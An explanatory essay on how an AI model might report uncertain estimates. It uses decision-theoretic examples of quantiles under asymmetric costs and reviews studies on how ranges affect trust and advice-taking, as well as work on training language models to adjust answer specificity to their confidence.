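A traveller asks how long the drive to the airport takes. A minute of lateness is as bad for her as nine minutes of waiting, so a = 9, b = 1, and she needs the 90% quantile. Suppose the assistant's belief about the drive time is a normal distribution with a mean of 50 minutes and a standard deviation of 10 minutes.

| Minutes she allows | Quantile | Expected minutes of waiting | Expected minutes late | Total cost, in minutes of waiting |
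|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50.0 | 50% | 4.0 | 4.0 | 39.9 |
| 56.7 | 75% | 8.2 | 1.5 | 21.7 |
| 62.8 | 90% | 13.3 | 0.5 | 17.5 |
| 66.4 | 95% | 16.7 | 0.2 | 18.5 |

"About 50 minutes" is the best estimate of the journey, but acting on it more than doubles her expected loss. Allowing 66.4 minutes, the top of the central 90% range, is slightly too cautious for her but adds only one minute to the expected loss of the best choice.

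The assistant could work out her quantile itself and answer "63 minutes", but it would have to explain the number, because if she mistakes it for the typical journey time and adds her own 13-minute margin, her expected loss rises to about 26.

The formula also assumes that every minute of lateness is equally bad, which isn't true for a flight. Suppose that missing the flight is as bad as waiting 300 minutes, however late she is. She should then keep adding time until another minute lowers her chance of missing the flight by less than about 1 in 300. That happens at 72 minutes, close to the 99% quantile and outside the 90% range.

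### One belief, three askers

The curve fitted to Houzz's figures gives a median cost of $75,000 for a major remodel of a large kitchen, with a 50% range of $52,000 to $108,000 and a 90% range of $31,000 to $183,000. Three people might ask about that kitchen for different reasons.

| Who asks | What a mistake costs | What serves them |
|---|---|---|
| A curious neighbour | Nothing much | "About $75,000, and half of such jobs cost $52,000 to $108,000" |
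| An owner setting money aside | 5 cents in lost interest per dollar too much, 15 cents in loan interest per dollar too little | The 75% quantile, $108,000 |
| A couple who would have to sell their house if the bill passed $200,000 | Their home | The chance of passing $200,000, about 3.5% |

The couple don't need a range. From "$31,000 to $183,000, with 90% probability" they could only work out that their risk is below 5%. The 3.5% is the least reliable number in the table, because Houzz's figures fix the curve only at the median and the 90th percentile, and estimates beyond the 90th percentile depend on the curve's assumed shape.

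The wording of a question often shows what kind of user is asking. An assistant should answer "How much should I set aside?" with a higher quantile than "What do kitchens cost?", even if the user never mentions interest rates.

### A median, a 50% range and a 90% range

When the wording gives no clue, the assistant can report several quantiles and let the user choose. A median with a 50% and a 90% range gives five quantiles. By the formula, the median suits someone for whom falling short and overshooting are equally bad. The top of the 50% range suits someone for whom falling short is 3 times as bad as overshooting, and the top of the 90% range suits someone for whom it is 19 times as bad. The bottoms of the two ranges suit people for whom overshooting is worse by the same ratios.

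Most people's ratios fall somewhere in between. Suppose the belief is a normal distribution and each user picks the reported number that suits them best. The table covers users with ratios of up to 19 to 1 in either direction. For the worst-placed of these users, it compares their expected loss with what it would be if they knew the whole distribution.

| What the assistant reports | Extra cost for the worst-placed user |
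|---|---|
| Median only | 287% |
| Median and 90% range | 31% |
| Median, 50% range and 90% range | 11% |

A user can do better still by picking a number between two of the reported ones. Beyond 19 to 1, the five numbers become less adequate. At 99 to 1, someone who uses the top of the 90% range loses 40% more than necessary.

More quantiles would reduce these losses further, and in theory they can never do harm. In the early 1950s the mathematician David Blackwell showed that if you discard or scramble part of a source of information, anyone who makes the best use of what they have will do at least as well on average with the original, whatever they use it for. You can turn five quantiles into a 90% range by crossing out the middle three, but you can't recover all five from the range. An ideal user would therefore always accept the extra quantiles, and ignore them if they didn't help.

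Real users have to read the numbers and pick the right one. *U-Lens* (2026) describes the difficulty in long answers, where people have limited time and effort and must work out which uncertain parts deserve attention. A renovation estimate with ten items and five quantiles for each would contain fifty numbers. One range for the total is more useful than ten for the parts, partly because adding up the items' high quantiles overstates the high end of the total. Suppose each item has a mean of $7,500 and a standard deviation of $2,000, and the costs are independent and normally distributed. The ten 95% quantiles add up to about $108,000, but the 95% quantile of the total is about $85,000, because the items rarely all run over together.

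Adding even one range can do harm if readers mistake a 50% interval for a 95% one, as Gelman warned. In the airport example, adding the 50% range to the median and the 90% range saves a traveller with a ratio of 3 to 1 the equivalent of about 3 minutes of waiting. But a traveller with a ratio of 19 to 1 who mistakes the top of the 50% range for the worst case loses the equivalent of 16 minutes. If both kinds of traveller are equally common, the extra range does more harm than good once a fifth of those with the 19 to 1 ratio make that mistake.

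### Ranges lower trust less than vague words do

An assistant's developer might worry that giving any range makes the answer look less reliable. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, India's tigers or global warming. Some saw only a number, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range ("minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000") or a sentence saying that the figure was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower". The sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.75 standard deviations. The range lowered it by 0.17, which could be due to chance, and did not change trust in the people who wrote the report.

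Across the four experiments, ranges lowered trust in the number by an average of 0.15 standard deviations, and explicit verbal warnings lowered it by 0.55. The warnings had a larger effect partly because they made the numbers seem much more uncertain than the ranges did. Some loss of trust is appropriate, since a reader who took the figure for an exact count should trust it less after learning that it isn't one.

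The third experiment compared seven ways of expressing uncertainty about a fall in unemployment. Adding only the word "estimated" left trust intact, but readers didn't notice any uncertainty. A range with a point estimate ("116,000 (range between 17,000 and 215,000)") conveyed the uncertainty without a significant loss of trust in the number. The same range without the point estimate reduced trust. This is another reason to give the median along with the range.

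On the BBC's website, 1,531 readers answered questions about an article that gave the unemployment rate as 3.9%, as "an estimated 3.9%", or as "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Those who saw the range thought the figure slightly more uncertain but trusted it about as much. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, which tested COVID-19 statistics with 10,519 people, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) similarly found that a range may slightly lower trust in the number but doesn't affect trust in its source. But people can interpret a range differently, which averages can hide. In older studies that *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reviews, 25% to 49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of the opposite.

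These experiments mostly used narrow ranges for published statistics, and the ranges came without a stated probability. People may react differently to a kitchen estimate whose upper end is six times its lower end. In the second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved and doubled the width of the unemployment range, and people didn't perceive the number as any more or less uncertain. Without context, readers may not know whether a range is wide.

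### People follow advice slightly more often when it comes with a range

What people do with the number matters more than whether they trust it. Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied...*, ran 12 studies with 17,615 participants, who could earn a bonus for accuracy. In most of the studies, participants predicted something, such as the total points in an American football game, and then saw the best guess of a statistical model or a human adviser. Half saw only "45 total points", and the other half also learned that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. They then chose whether to submit their own prediction or the adviser's.

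People chose the advice about 3 percentage points more often when it came with a range. The effect went in that direction in 11 of the 12 studies and was statistically significant in seven. In one of the seven, people guessed how 100 others had answered survey questions. They followed the adviser 34.8% of the time without a range, 40.6% with a 75% range and 40.8% with a 95% range.

Participants were usually right to follow the advice, because the model's guesses were closer to the truth than their own. But adding a range made bad advice more persuasive too. In one baseball study, the adviser's guesses were random numbers, and adding a range raised the share of people who chose them from 31.1% to 35.4%. In another, the range had about the same effect on good and random advice. A range therefore seems to make advice more credible without helping people judge how good it is.

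### AI advice with wide and narrow ranges

Ranges can help people judge advice when some are much wider than others. Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (*Balancing the Unknown*, 2025) asked 80 people to estimate the prices of 12 American houses each. After each estimate, participants saw an AI system's range, which varied in width from 3% to 90% either side of its midpoint, and could revise their answer. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the midpoint.

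People changed their estimates less when the system gave a wider range. This was the right response, because the researchers had placed the midpoints of wider ranges further from the true price. It made no significant difference whether the system attributed its uncertainty to random variation in prices or to gaps in its own knowledge.

Whether a participant's first estimate fell inside the range mattered more. For very narrow ranges, the fitted model predicts that people move 88% of the way to the midpoint if their estimate was outside the range, but only 30% if it was inside. Someone whose estimate is inside the range has been told that it is plausible, and a bare range gives them no reason to prefer the middle, though a stated median would.

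In Asrzad, Tripathi and Li (2026), *More Than Confidence Scores*, 240 people predicted health insurance costs with an AI system's help. Telling them about the system's uncertainty reduced their reliance on its predictions, compared with showing the predictions alone, but they were slightly more satisfied and found the system more useful. Reliance fell more when the uncertainty came from randomness in the data than when it came from gaps in the system's knowledge. Holstein and colleagues did not find this difference.

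The drop in reliance also seems to conflict with Gaertig and Simmons, whose participants followed advice more often when it came with a range. The tasks and measures differ too much to say why. Whether more reliance is good depends on whether the advice beats the person's own judgment. None of these experiments included the test that the airport problem requires, in which people see different sets of quantiles, make decisions where one kind of error is worse than the other, and bear the consequences of their mistakes.

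### Training a model to choose how specific to be

An assistant can give a vaguer answer instead of adding a range. "He was born in the 1870s" is a ten-year range without a stated confidence level. Two projects have taught language models to choose how vague to be.

Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, let the user set the accuracy and then look for the most specific answer that meets it. Their method works like this:

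1. Ask a model the same question 100 times and group the answers that mean the same thing.
2. Start with the most common answer and add the others in order of similarity. For the date of Brexit, if the most common answer is 2020, then 2019 joins before 2016.
3. At several stages, have a second model write a statement that covers the answers included so far and excludes the rest.
4. Use questions with known answers to find how large a share of the 100 answers the statement has to cover to reach the required accuracy.

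The last step is a form of conformal prediction, so the accuracy guarantee holds on average across similar questions. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, accuracy on new questions stayed within the guaranteed region. Jiang and colleagues report that their small model became more accurate than the much larger GPT-4o, which gets 38.2% right. But they changed the marking so that a vaguer answer counts as correct, so accuracy alone can't show whether the answers were still useful.

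They also trained a model to do the rewriting in one step for a requested confidence level. It left the founding date of the United States unchanged at every level. For a man named Miguel Díaz, it changed "May 8, 1994" to "the year 1994" at a moderate level. At a higher level, it wrote that he was born on "a day that is not a typical or common birthdate", which rules out almost no dates.

Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, include usefulness in the score. They asked four models for the birth and death dates and places of 1,640 famous people, 20 times each. The training target was the most specific value that at least 16 of the 20 answers shared. If a model gave many different birthdays for Albert Einstein but nearly all were in 1879, it was trained to answer "1879". If the answers shared nothing, it was trained to say "I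 don't know". A small set of other questions made up 5% of the training weight, and their targets depended on whether the model could recognize the right answer.

A correct date earns

G = ln(1,000 / width in years) / ln(365,000),

which treats a range of 1,000 years as worthless and an exact day as worth 1. A century earns 0.18, a decade 0.36 and a year 0.54. A wrong answer scores −1, whatever its width, and no answer scores 0.

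### How the penalty for errors sets the width

Suppose a model estimates that it has a 50% chance of getting the exact day right, 85% for the year, 95% for the decade and 99% for the century. The table gives the expected score of each answer under Ellinger and Groh's penalty of 1 and under three other penalties.

| Answer | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
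| Day | **0.50** | 0.00 | −1.00 | −4.50 |
| Year | 0.46 | **0.31** | 0.01 | −1.04 |
| Decade | 0.34 | 0.29 | **0.19** | −0.16 |
| Century | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.15 | **0.08** |
| No answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model's probabilities are the same in every column, but the best answer widens from a day to a century as the penalty for errors rises. At a penalty of 20, it is best not to answer. At a penalty of 1, giving an exact day is better than not answering if the day is at least 50% likely to be right, but a century must be at least 85% likely because a correct century scores so little.

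A score like this can't measure whether a stated 90% confidence is calibrated, because the evaluator's penalty determines how confident the model needs to be to answer. It also treats all misses alike. If the correct answer is 1880, "1879" and "1600" both score −1.

The table below gives the results for dates, with scores multiplied by 100. The last column gives the untrained model's score after rounding all its answers to one fixed level, such as the year, with the level chosen in hindsight to give the best score.

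| Model | Wrong answers before training | Wrong answers after | Score before | Score after | Best fixed level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 86% | 14% | −73.5 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 61% | 10% | −23.8 | 29.6 | 15.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39% | 20% | 20.0 | 37.5 | 29.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 48% | 36% | −2.6 | 15.5 | 29.9 |

Training improved every model's score for dates. Ministral and Qwen also scored better by adapting the width to the question than by using the best fixed width, although Qwen's advantage might be due to chance. LFM scored the same either way. Asking the untrained models to give a broader answer when unsure changed their scores by at most 10 points.

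Gemma, the largest model, would have done better if it had given only the year every time. Its 20 answers often agreed on an exact day, and exact days made up 59% of its training targets for dates, compared with 5% for LFM. But a model can repeat the same mistake 20 times, and Gemma's dates were still wrong more than a third of the time. Ellinger and Groh think that using the same 80% threshold for every model may have contributed.

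For places, the three smaller models improved and Gemma got slightly worse. But without the penalty, those three models' scores for places, and Qwen's for dates, fell after training because the models lost more correct detail than they gained. Whether the training helped therefore depends on how much a wrong answer harms the person who asked, and one fixed penalty can't be right for both the neighbour and the couple who might lose their house.

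### What a published guideline leaves open

Developers could settle some of this in the documents that describe how their assistants should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls its Model Spec a "formal framework for model behavior", and Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, say that it includes defaults for honesty and factuality. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists two relevant principles from an earlier version: "Express uncertainty" and "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate".

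An assistant could follow both principles and still answer the kitchen question with a 50% range, a 90% range or the word "roughly". It would also have to decide whether to ask about the job, the user's budget, or neither.

### Three possible defaults

The simplest default is a 90% range for every estimate. Users would have to learn only one level, and evaluators could check it against outcomes. Naming a level in the prompt also improved models' ranges in QuantSightBench. The best objection is that 90% ranges are often too wide for everyday questions. *The case for overconfidence is overstated* gives the example of a guest who, asked when he will arrive for dinner, answers "Between 5 and 8" instead of "5:30ish". The host needs to know when to put the food in the oven, and the bounds of a 90% range are the right numbers only for someone for whom an error in one direction is 19 times as bad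 as an equal error in the other. The assistant can meet much of this objection by also giving the median.

The second default is a conversational range with its confidence level stated, such as "probably $52,000 to $108,000, though about half of these jobs fall outside that". A reader of the same post suggested that people's everyday ranges are close to 50% intervals, so this matches what users usually hear. But if users overlook the level, it most hurts those with the most to lose, like the cautious traveller who takes the top of the 50% range for the worst case. Gaertig and Simmons found that people followed advice with a 75% range and a 95% range equally often, which gives some reason to worry that users will overlook it.

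The third default is to ask about the stakes before answering. Only this default could give the couple the probability they need, but it delays every answer, including those to idle questions, and few people know their own cost ratio. It also helps little in ordinary cases, because users with ratios up to 19 to 1 who are given a median and two ranges can already keep their cost within about 11% of the lowest possible if they pick the right number. A question about the job is usually more useful, because the answer can roughly halve the spread of the assistant's belief on a logarithmic scale.

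The second default is the best starting point if the assistant adds the median and a clear warning about the upper tail. It could answer, "I'd estimate about $75,000. Half of jobs like this cost between $52,000 and $108,000, and about one in twenty costs more than $183,000. Is there an amount you couldn't go over?" The neighbour can stop reading after the first sentence, the owner has the figure to set aside, and the couple have a reason to mention their limit.

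The warning's accuracy depends on the assistant's calibration. In QuantSightBench, GPT-5.4's 90% ranges contained the truth about 75% of the time. If an assistant has that coverage and its misses fall equally on both sides, the chance that the true value lies beyond a given end of the range is one in eight rather than one in twenty.
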